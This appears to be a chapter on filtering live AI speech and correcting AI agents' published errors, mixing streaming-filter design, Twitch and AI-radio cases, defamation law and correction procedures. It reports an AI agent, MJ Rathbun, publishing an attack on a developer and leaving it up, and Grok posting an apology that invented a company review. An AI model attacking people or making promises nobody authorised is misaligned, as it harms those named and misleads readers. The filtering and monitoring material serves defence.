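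If a sentence fails the check, the service can ask the model for another or play a standby line. It should check the replacement too. It also needs to remove the rejected sentence from the text the model reads next, or the model might refer back to it. A presenter who says "as I was saying about the treasurer" would reveal part of what the check blocked.

Checking one sentence at a time misses accusations made across several sentences. "The treasurer collected the roof money in May" and "In June he bought a new car" are each harmless alone, but together they suggest that he stole the money. The checking program should read each new sentence together with the last few minutes of the broadcast, including anything a guest or viewer said.

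Some models produce speech directly, without first producing a complete text. The operator then has to buffer the sound and transcribe it with speech recognition, which adds the recogniser's errors to the filter's. A check of the text also can't detect a mispronounced name, a voice that imitates a real person, or anything in the pictures of a video stream. If a person also speaks on the programme, the ordinary delay has to cover their speech.

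### Checking a stream in segments

An operator who doesn't want to wait for complete sentences can check shorter pieces. The right length depends on how much context a rule needs:

| Segment | Approximate speech | What the check can judge |
|---|---|---|
| One word | 0.4 seconds | Listed slurs and swear words |
| 17 words | 7 seconds | Insults and threats, though it may split a claim |
| One 25-word sentence | 10 seconds | Most single claims |
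| 150 words | 1 minute | Accusations spread over several sentences |

The segments can overlap, so that each check includes the text before it. Similarly, OpenAI's 2025 documentation for its voice-agent software says that, by default, the software checks the model's words after every 100 characters, or about 17 words, and can interrupt the voice if a check fails. This relies on the voice lagging far enough behind the text that the audience hasn't yet heard the offending words.

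Other services check output after releasing it. Microsoft's documentation for its Azure service describes an asynchronous filter that releases text immediately and guarantees a warning within about 1,000 characters of a violation. A model writing 50 words a second produces 1,000 characters in about 3.5 seconds. A voice reading the text aloud speaks only about nine words in that time and needs more than a minute to finish. The warning can therefore arrive before the voice reaches the violation, except near the start of a reply, when the voice has hardly fallen behind the text. An operator can fix this by delaying the voice for the first few seconds.

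A program can sometimes recognise a harmful reply from its opening. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) trained a monitor that read replies as a model produced them. After reading an average of 18% of each reply, it scored above 0.95 on F1, a combined measure of missed items and false alarms. This result is encouraging for replies such as weapons instructions, which are usually harmful from the start. It is less reassuring for defamation, because the first 18% of the sentence about the treasurer, "The treasurer of our", contains no accusation.

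A short delay does not make the filter more accurate. Suppose an AI radio presenter talks for a quarter of every hour, day and night. It would speak about 54,000 words a day, or 2,160 sentences of 25 words. If the filter wrongly stopped between 1.5% and 5% of harmless sentences, as the general models did with harmless Bluesky posts, it would wrongly stop between 32 and 108 sentences a day. Each false alarm does little harm, because the model can write another sentence in half a second. An operator can therefore set the filter for live speech much more strictly than one that sends drafts to a human reviewer.

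### AI performers on Twitch

The streaming site Twitch suspended two AI performers early in 2023. One was *Nothing, Forever*, an endless animated parody of the sitcom *Seinfeld* with dialogue written by a language model. In February its main character made transphobic remarks in a stand-up routine, and Twitch suspended the channel for 14 days.

The show's creators traced the remarks to a change of model. When OpenAI's most capable GPT-3 model, Davinci, had technical trouble, they switched to a less capable one, Curie, to keep the show running. They had also mistakenly believed that OpenAI's content moderation tool was checking the dialogue. Before the show returned in March, they worked on adding the tool and looked for a second filter as a backup.

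When the usual model fails, the operator of an endless show is under pressure to keep something on the air. A recorded loop or a holding screen is the safer fallback. If the operator wants a backup model, it needs its own trial, and the release service should not voice any text without a recorded verdict from the filter. That check would have shown the creators within seconds that nothing was checking their dialogue.

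Neuro-sama is an animated character, created by a programmer known as Vedal, that plays video games and talks with viewers. In late 2022 it questioned whether the Holocaust had happened, and Vedal strengthened its filters. Twitch suspended the channel for two weeks in January 2023 for hateful conduct, but did not publicly identify which remark led to the suspension.

When Neuro-sama's filter blocks a reply, the character says "Filtered" instead. This fills the silence and is honest with the audience about the block, but viewers can also use it to learn which questions get close to the limit. A neutral change of subject would give them less information.

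### AI-run radio

Radio companies can connect an AI presenter directly to the automation system that puts a station on the air. Reuters Institute's *Is it possible to build a local radio station powered by AI?* is an interview with the head of a company that sells such a presenter. Its software scans social networks and 250,000 news sources for local trends and passes them to a synthetic voice. Airing trending stories without review is risky because a false accusation can trend as easily as a true one.

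A narrower task leaves less to check. The Australian station CADA used an AI presenter called Thy on a weekday music show for about six months in 2024 and 2025 before outsiders noticed that the voice was synthetic. A presenter who mainly links songs can work from scripts that someone reviewed a day earlier, and listeners lose nothing from the delay.

Android Authority describes a more ambitious experiment by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses. In its Andon FM project, the company gave four AI models a radio station each and expected them to broadcast indefinitely. Among them, Claude Opus 4.7 ran Thinking Frequencies, GPT-5.5 ran OpenAIR and Gemini 3.1 Pro ran Backlink Broadcast.

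If the four stations each carried speech for a quarter of the time, they would produce about 216,000 words a day. A person would need more than 14 hours to read all of it in advance. A practical system would check every sentence automatically, hold any that mention a living person, and have someone read those in batches while the station plays music. If the model writes its next spoken link at the start of a four-minute song, a reviewer has four minutes to read perhaps 100 words.

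### When a broadcaster answers for live speech

Courts and legislators have long recognised that broadcasters can't always stop a person from saying something defamatory. In England, section 1 of the Defamation Act 1996 offers a defence to someone who was not the author, editor or publisher of a statement. The broadcaster of a live programme can qualify if it had "no effective control over the maker of the statement". It must also have taken reasonable care and had no knowledge or reason to believe that it was helping to publish something defamatory.

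A court deciding whether the broadcaster took reasonable care considers the circumstances of the broadcast and the speaker's previous conduct. A station that airs a guest with a record of wild accusations without a broadcast delay would therefore have a weak case. The defence concerns live transmission, so it gives little help to a broadcaster that knows about a statement but leaves the recording online.

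American courts have disagreed about call-in shows. In *Snowden v. Pearl River Broadcasting*, a Louisiana appeals court ruled in 1971 against a station that had let anonymous callers make accusations about illegal drugs. The court considered the station reckless because it had invited people to speak freely on a subject likely to produce accusations, with no delay or other safeguard.

In *Adams v. Frontier Broadcasting*, the Wyoming Supreme Court reached the opposite result in 1976. An anonymous caller had said on air that a former state insurance commissioner lost the post for dishonesty. The court held that the lack of a delay did not amount to actual malice, which the former commissioner had to prove. It also worried that stations required to use delays would cut off callers too readily and restrict public debate. The networks made a similar argument to the Federal Communications Commission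 30 years later.

The rulings leave the legal position of a station without a delay uncertain. *Adams* helps a station most when the claimant is a public official or public figure. A private claimant usually has to prove only negligence, and a delay that required expensive equipment in 1976 now takes a few lines of software. A court could reasonably expect a careful station to use one, at least on a programme that invites accusations.

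### Can an operator blame its own system?

Live broadcasters are spared liability because they don't control the speaker. In 1959 the US Supreme Court held in *Farmers Union v. WDAY* that a station was immune from a libel claim over a political candidate's speech. Federal law forbade the station to censor candidates, so it would have been unfair to hold it liable for what they said.

The operator of a language model can usually read each sentence, or have a program read it, before the voice speaks it. A broadcaster can't do this with a guest. The operator also writes the instructions, chooses the model, and can stop the voice without cutting off a person who has a right to speak. An English court would probably find that this amounts to effective control, even if the operator argued that it doesn't control output nobody can predict. The court might also treat the operator as the statement's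 editor, which the 1996 Act defines partly by responsibility for the decision to publish.

A Pennsylvania case from 1939, *Summit Hotel v. National Broadcasting*, makes a similar distinction. The singer Al Jolson departed from the script of a live programme and called a hotel "rotten". Jolson worked for the company that had hired NBC's airtime, and NBC had reviewed the script and had no reason to expect the remark. The court held that NBC was not liable, but distinguished this from a remark by a station's own employee. An AI presenter isn't an employee, but one run by the operator is much closer to an employee than to a guest who works for another company. An operator who knows that models depart from their instructions also can't claim, as NBC could, that it had no reason to expect such a remark.

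*Adams* might help an operator a little more, because it concerned what the station knew rather than whom it employed. The operator could cite it to argue that failing to check speech doesn't prove actual malice. The court's concern for public debate is harder to invoke, because a filter that makes an AI presenter rephrase a sentence doesn't silence anyone the way a delay could silence a caller.

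The old reasoning still applies when a person phones a programme that an AI presents. The operator doesn't control what the caller says and can use an ordinary delay to show reasonable care. But if the AI agrees with the caller's accusation or repeats it in a summary, those words are the operator's. Messages that viewers type for the AI to read aloud fall between these two cases. Viewers write them, but they arrive as text, so the operator has the same chance to check them as anything the model writes. The release log would record how many seconds passed before the AI read a message aloud, and a claimant's lawyer would ask why no program had checked it in that time.

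## Correcting and withdrawing what got through

Even a strict filter lets some bad posts through, and the operator then has to fix them publicly. A correction replaces a wrong statement with the right one, and a retraction withdraws the whole item. Newspapers and broadcasters have written rules for both, and regulators have applied them even to single tweets.

### What publishers' rules require

Many British newspapers have contracts with the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), a regulator that enforces the Editors' Code of Practice. The code requires them to correct a significant inaccuracy "promptly and with due prominence" and to apologise where appropriate (Editors' Code of Practice Committee, 2026). They must also give people a fair opportunity to reply when reasonably called for, and keep in-house procedures that resolve complaints swiftly.

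A correction's due prominence depends on how serious and visible the error was, and on its consequences. IPSO's *Due prominence in printed media* (2022) describes an error on page three of the *Press and Journal*, which the newspaper offered to correct on page five or six. IPSO ordered a correction on page three or further forward, and another on the newspaper's homepage, because the paper had no fixed corrections column where readers would know to look.

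IPSO's *Due Prominence in Digital Media* explains that publishers should generally correct a social media post on the same platform and account, so an error in an Instagram Story should be corrected in an Instagram Story. The correction has to identify the original error and give the right information. According to IPSO's *Guidance on social media*, the *Daily Telegraph* tweeted a misleading headline about imported coronavirus cases and offered to tweet a link to the amended article, but IPSO wanted the tweet itself to explain what had been misleading. Deleting the post isn't enough either. HoldtheFrontPage reports that the *Liverpool Echo* deleted a tweet about a supposed murder after police called the death an accident, and IPSO still ordered a correction on Twitter.

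Broadcasters have a similar duty under Rule 5.2 in Ofcom's *Section five* (2021), by which significant mistakes in news should normally be "acknowledged and corrected on air quickly". In February 2021 a BBC reporter said that Alex Salmond, Scotland's former first minister, thought his successor should resign. Salmond had actually told a parliamentary committee that it was not for him to suggest the consequences. The reporter posted a clarification on Twitter that appeared in more than 1.2 million users' timelines or search results, and a later bulletin that night gave Salmond's position correctly. Ofcom's *BBC News at Six* (2022) nevertheless found a breach, because people who had watched the six o'clock bulletin might not have seen the tweet.

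The European Audiovisual Observatory describes a clearer failure. Channel 5 News wrongly reported in September 2018 that two survivors of a nerve-agent attack had died, and took more than a week to correct the error.

American newspapers set their own rules. Under a policy archived in February 2020, The Washington Post corrects a false news alert with another alert. If an error undermines a whole article, the newspaper may add an editor's note, which a senior editor must approve.

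An operator can apply these rules to an agent's output as follows.

| Where the error appeared | Where the correction goes |
|---|---|
| Social media post, still up or deleted | A new post on the same account |
| Text of an article, since amended | A note at the end of the article |
| Text of an article, not amended | A note directly under the headline |
| Headline | A separate correction, linked from the homepage if the error is serious |
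| Phone notification or email | A second message to the same recipients |
| Live speech | A spoken correction, at a time when the same audience is likely to be listening |

### A procedure for the operator

Publishers' rules mostly cover the correction itself. An agent's operator has more to do, because the agent may repeat the error while someone is still investigating it.

1. Receive the complaint. Accept it by any route, log the time, and pass anything about a real person to a named member of staff.
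2. Freeze related output. Hold every scheduled post and reply about the same person or subject, and hide the disputed post if it makes a serious accusation.
3. Preserve the record. Save the post as the public saw it, with its view count, replies and reposts, and keep the release log for that item.
4. Decide. Compare the post with its sources, then choose between leaving it, clarifying it, correcting it and retracting it.
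5. Correct the error where it appeared.
6. Notify people who replied to the post or shared it.
7. Tell the person harmed what the agent published, how long it was up, how many people saw it and what the operator has done.
8. Fix the cause, search for other posts with the same fault, and only then lift the freeze.

The operator freezes publication before deciding whether a complaint is valid because a mistaken freeze usually does little harm. If the complaint is baseless, the operator has delayed a few posts by an hour. Emergency alerts are an exception, so a person should take them over until the freeze ends.

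Deleting a post can destroy its view count, which the operator may later need to show how far an accusation spread. Hiding the post instead, where the platform allows that, preserves the evidence. Illegal images need different treatment, because even keeping a copy can be a crime. For those, the operator should block access, log the item's identifier, and ask the police or an official reporting hotline what it must keep.

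A complaint may be about an accurate statement, and Ethics and Journalism's *Best Practices* advises newsrooms never to correct one, even under pressure. This advice is harder for an agent's operator to follow than for an editor, because no reporter can explain where the statement came from. If the saved sources don't support the statement and the operator can't find others that do, the operator should withdraw it without waiting for the complainant to disprove it.

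Newspapers are reluctant to delete articles. The Washington Post does not grant requests to take articles down but considers a correction or a follow-up, for example if prosecutors dropped charges it had reported. This policy protects a historical record that reporters and editors stood behind. An agent's reply to a stranger rarely has value as a historical record, so an operator can delete more freely, as long as it discloses the deletion.

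PBS's *Be Transparent About Corrections* describes how staff of the American public broadcaster correct social media posts. They take a screenshot of the wrong post, delete it, and publish a new post that begins with "CORRECTION:", includes the screenshot, gives the right information and mentions the deletion. In limited cases, they correct the post in a reply and leave the original up, to preserve the discussion under it.

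The screenshot is a poor idea when the error is an accusation, because it publishes the accusation again. Newsrooms already disagree about repeating errors. *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* include the mistake so that readers can judge how serious it was, while Reuters avoids restating it unless the correction would make no sense otherwise. Carol Robidoux, who publishes a local news site in New Hampshire, told the Concord Monitor (2025) that she "was taught never to repeat the mistake". An operator can follow the first practice for figures and the second for people:

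- "CORRECTION: On 3 May this account gave the river level at Elm Bridge as 4.1 metres. It was 1.4 metres. We have deleted the original post."
- "CORRECTION: On 3 May this account made an allegation about Jane Smith. It was false. We have deleted it and apologise to her."

If a correction concerns an accusation against someone, it is worth showing it to her before publishing it. She may prefer that it not name her again, or she may want it to be more specific because everyone she knows has read the accusation.

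Reaching people who shared the post is the step most likely to fail. The operator can reply in each large thread, but X blocks most uninvited replies sent through its API, so staff may have to post them by hand. If a Community Note later appears on a post, X notifies people who had liked, replied to or reposted it. This only works while the post is up, which is one reason to correct an ordinary factual error without deleting the post.

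As part of the last step, the operator should remove the false claim from the agent's notes and from any old posts the agent reads as background, and add the claim to the release service's blocked list.

### Apologies that nobody made

A correction has to come from somebody who can find out what happened and keep any promise the correction makes. At the start of January 2026, after Grok had generated a sexualised image of two young girls, its account posted a message of deep regret. The message described "a failure in safeguards" and said xAI was reviewing the matter to prevent a recurrence. News reports treated this as a company statement. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) pointed out that Grok had written it because a user asked for an apology. The site could not reach xAI and found no official acknowledgement on the accounts of Grok, xAI, X's safety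 team or Elon Musk. Its article still opened by saying that the chatbot had "admitted" to generating such images.

The promise of a review was the most misleading part, because a reader who believed it would have thought someone was dealing with the problem. Another user could presumably have asked for a defiant refusal to apologise and got one instead.

The agent MJ Rathbun published its apology on the same blog as its attack on Scott Shambaugh but left the attack up, so readers who followed a link to the attack had no reason to see the apology. The Shamblog reports that commenters who sided with the agent had generally come from direct links to the agent's blog, while people who read Shambaugh's account or the full GitHub discussion were less likely to side with it. A notice at the top of the attack post would have reached the readers that post was misleading.

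On The Shamblog, Shambaugh treats the attack's continued presence online as a sign that no operator was watching. The operator posted their own statement on the same blog as the attack, so they could presumably have removed the attack too. Shambaugh called the apology in that statement half-hearted.

The release service should block any draft in which an agent apologises for a published error, admits fault or promises a remedy. A model can help write the statement, but a named person should check each fact against the log, remove any promise nobody has agreed to keep, and publish it. In the meantime, the agent can answer questions with a fixed sentence, such as "A member of staff is looking into this post", if it's true.

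### How Ars Technica withdrew its story

Ars Technica's article about the attack on Shambaugh, published on Friday 13 February 2026, contained invented quotations. Ars had not contacted him, and he pointed out on his blog that the quotations were false. A staff member then told readers in the site's forum that Ars had pulled the story, locked the comments and begun an investigation that would probably take until Monday. The forum message and MediaPost's *AI Goes Awry* both date the removal to that Friday, but TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* dates it to two days after publication.

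On Sunday, editor-in-chief Ken Fisher apologised in Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) and wrote that publishing the quotations had broken the site's written policy on AI. He added that staff had reviewed other recent work and found no further problems. Futurism later confirmed that Ars had dismissed the reporter.

This was a much better response than either machine-written apology. Ars took the story down before it had a full explanation, told readers what it was doing, and had the person in charge take responsibility for the result. It also looked for the same fault elsewhere, a step that small operators could easily forget. The equivalent for an agent that had invented one quotation would be to check every quotation it had published against the saved sources.

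Aftermath's *Story About AI Being Mean Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI* objected that journalists generally amend inaccurate stories rather than delete them. Ars could have replaced the false quotations with real ones from Shambaugh's blog and added a note. A full retraction still seems justified, because an editor who finds that one part of a story is invented has reason to distrust the rest, and checking it all takes time. But the deletion made it harder for readers to see which sentences were false, and a short list in the editor's note would have solved that.

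### What stays behind after removal

The retracted Ars article is still readable in a web archive. Publishers can't control copies like this, but removal can also fail on their own sites, as it did with Grok's images.

Engadget reported that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample, about 29 of 101, were still accessible on X on 15 January 2026. If the sample was representative, about 6,700 of the estimated 23,000 such images were still up. Restricting new images does not remove existing ones, and finding and removing those needs its own staff and deadline.

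Some of the images also remained available at direct web addresses after their posts were deleted. A platform usually stores a picture as a separate file that the post links to. Deleting the post removes the link but can leave the file on the server, where anyone who saved its address can still open and share it.

An operator can check in a minute whether a deleted post's pictures are still online. It should save the address of every picture it publishes and, after a deletion, open each address in a browser that isn't signed in. If a picture loads, the operator has to ask the platform to delete the file. It should also ask search engines to drop their stored copies, and check any newsletter, feed or second account the agent sends its posts to.

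An operator can't recall screenshots of a post or erase it from the memories of other people's agents. The person harmed may also want some evidence kept, as Shambaugh did when he asked GitHub to keep MJ Rathbun's account. The operator can usually remove the post and still preserve evidence by replacing the post with a notice and giving the person a private copy.

### How quickly views happen

Half of a typical post's views come within about 80 minutes. Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023) estimated this in *The Half-Life of a Tweet* by repeatedly recording the view counts of new posts on Twitter. If views decline at a steady rate, the share that has already happened after *t* minutes is:

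1 − 2^(−*t*/80)

| Time until removal | Views that have already happened | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 8% | An operator with somebody on call |
| 80 minutes | 50% | |
| 3 hours | 79% | The least time xAI took to act in July 2025 after noticing Grok's bad replies |
| 6.2 hours | 96% | The median wait for approval of a Community Note |
| 16 hours | 99.98% | The time Grok's faulty update was live |

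The formula underestimates views in the first few minutes. Views peaked on average 72 seconds after posting, so a post has probably received more than 8% of its views by the ten-minute mark. The formula also fits unusual posts poorly. An accusation that a celebrity shares the next day will get most of its views after that, and a blog post that ranks highly in a search for somebody's name can do harm for years. Removing a post late is therefore still worthwhile, but for most posts the first hour matters more than the rest of the week.

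### What a correction can repair

Studies of Community Notes measure the effect of correcting a post without removing it. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes Reduce Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, followed about 40,000 posts for which volunteers had proposed notes. They compared each post that received a visible note with a weighted mix of similar posts that didn't. After a note appeared, reposts fell by about 46% and views by about 14%. Over a post's whole life, the reductions were under 12% and under 6%.

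The difference between the two repost figures implies that roughly three-quarters of the reposts had already happened when the note arrived. This delay helps explain why *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (Chuai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) found no significant overall reduction in engagement with misleading posts after X introduced the system. An operator correcting its own agent can act sooner because it doesn't have to wait for volunteers to agree.

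People who see a correction tend to believe it, but it may not restore the reputation of the person accused. In *Belief Echoes* (2016), the political scientist Emily Thorson gave people false negative claims about a politician and then corrected them. Participants accepted the corrections but still thought less of the politician than people who had never seen the claim, even when the correction followed immediately. The experiments used fictional candidates, and attitudes to a friend or neighbour may be harder to change. The result is discouraging for a stranger whose name an employer looks up once, and it is the best reason to spend more on checking accusations before release than on correcting them later.

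Corrections may also reduce trust in the publisher. PBS cites a 2018 survey in which 86% of Americans called quick, open correction "very important" in deciding whether to trust a news organisation. But *The Corrections Dilemma* (Freitag, Gochee and colleagues, 2023) found in experiments that seeing an actual correction made people's beliefs more accurate but lowered their trust in the outlet. An operator that judges its corrections policy by audience ratings will be tempted to correct less. The case for correcting rests on the operator's duties to readers and the person harmed, and on the law.

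### Bloomberg's summaries

In January 2025, Bloomberg News began putting short AI-written summaries at the top of its articles and correcting errors after publication. By the end of March, it had corrected at least three dozen summaries, Katie Robertson reported in *The New York Times*. One had given the wrong timing for American tariffs, although the article itself was right.

Bloomberg replied that it publishes thousands of stories a day and that 99% of the summaries met its editorial standards. If it published only 1,000 summaries a day and 1% fell short, about 700 would have been substandard in those ten weeks. That is hard to reconcile with the roughly 36 known corrections unless most of the failures went uncorrected or were matters of style. The number of corrections an operator has published is a minimum for its errors, and it may be low only because nobody is checking.

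The approach was still more defensible than most. Each summary sat directly above a journalist's article, so readers could find the correct information there, and journalists could remove a summary at any time. Most of the known errors involved dates and figures rather than accusations against people. But publishing first and correcting later is a poor fit for market news, since a trader can act on a wrong tariff date within seconds. A program that compared every date and number in a summary with the article below it would have required few resources.

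### Laws that reward prompt correction

Some defamation laws reduce what a publisher has to pay if it corrects a false statement quickly. In England, sections 2 to 4 of the Defamation Act 1996 let a publisher make an "offer of amends" before it files a defence, in which it offers to publish a suitable correction and a sufficient apology, and to pay compensation and costs. If the claimant accepts, the lawsuit ends, and a judge sets the compensation if the two sides can't agree. Courts reduce the compensation substantially when the offer is prompt and sincere. In 2004, the Court of Appeal upheld a 50% reduction in a case the actor Jimmy Nail brought over a newspaper article and a book.

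If the claimant refuses, the offer is a complete defence unless the publisher knew, or had reason to believe, that the statement referred to the claimant and was both false and defamatory. In *Milne v Express Newspapers*, also in 2004, the Court of Appeal held that carelessness alone doesn't meet this test. An operator that never read the post could therefore still use the defence, but one that released it despite a filter's warning, or after an earlier complaint about the same claim, might lose it. A publisher that relies on the offer as a defence can't argue that the statement was true, so it needs to investigate before choosing this defence. The offer has to be in writing and refer to the Act, so an apology that an agent posted by itself doesn't qualify.

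California's retraction statute, section 48a of the Civil Code, covers broadcasters and daily and weekly news publications, including electronic ones. The claimant has 20 days after learning of the statement to make a written demand for a correction. If the publisher publishes the correction within three weeks of the demand, about as conspicuously as the original, the claimant can recover only specific financial losses. An agent that posts local news every day might qualify as a news publication, but a company's customer-service agent almost certainly wouldn't.

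The Uniform Correction or Clarification of Defamation Act, a model law from 1993, is more useful to ordinary operators because it isn't limited to the news media. North Dakota and Washington have enacted it, and Texas has a similar statute. A publisher that makes a sufficient correction within 45 days of a request is liable only for provable economic loss. The correction must be likely to reach substantially the same audience as the original, much as Ofcom required of the BBC. The model law also keeps the correction out of evidence at trial except to reduce damages, so an operator has less reason to fear that admitting an error will help the plaintiff.

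These deadlines suit newspapers with lawyers and weekly editions. An operator in California could leave a false accusation up for 20 days, correct it on the 21st and still qualify for the limit on damages, even though nearly all the post's readers would have seen it on the first day.
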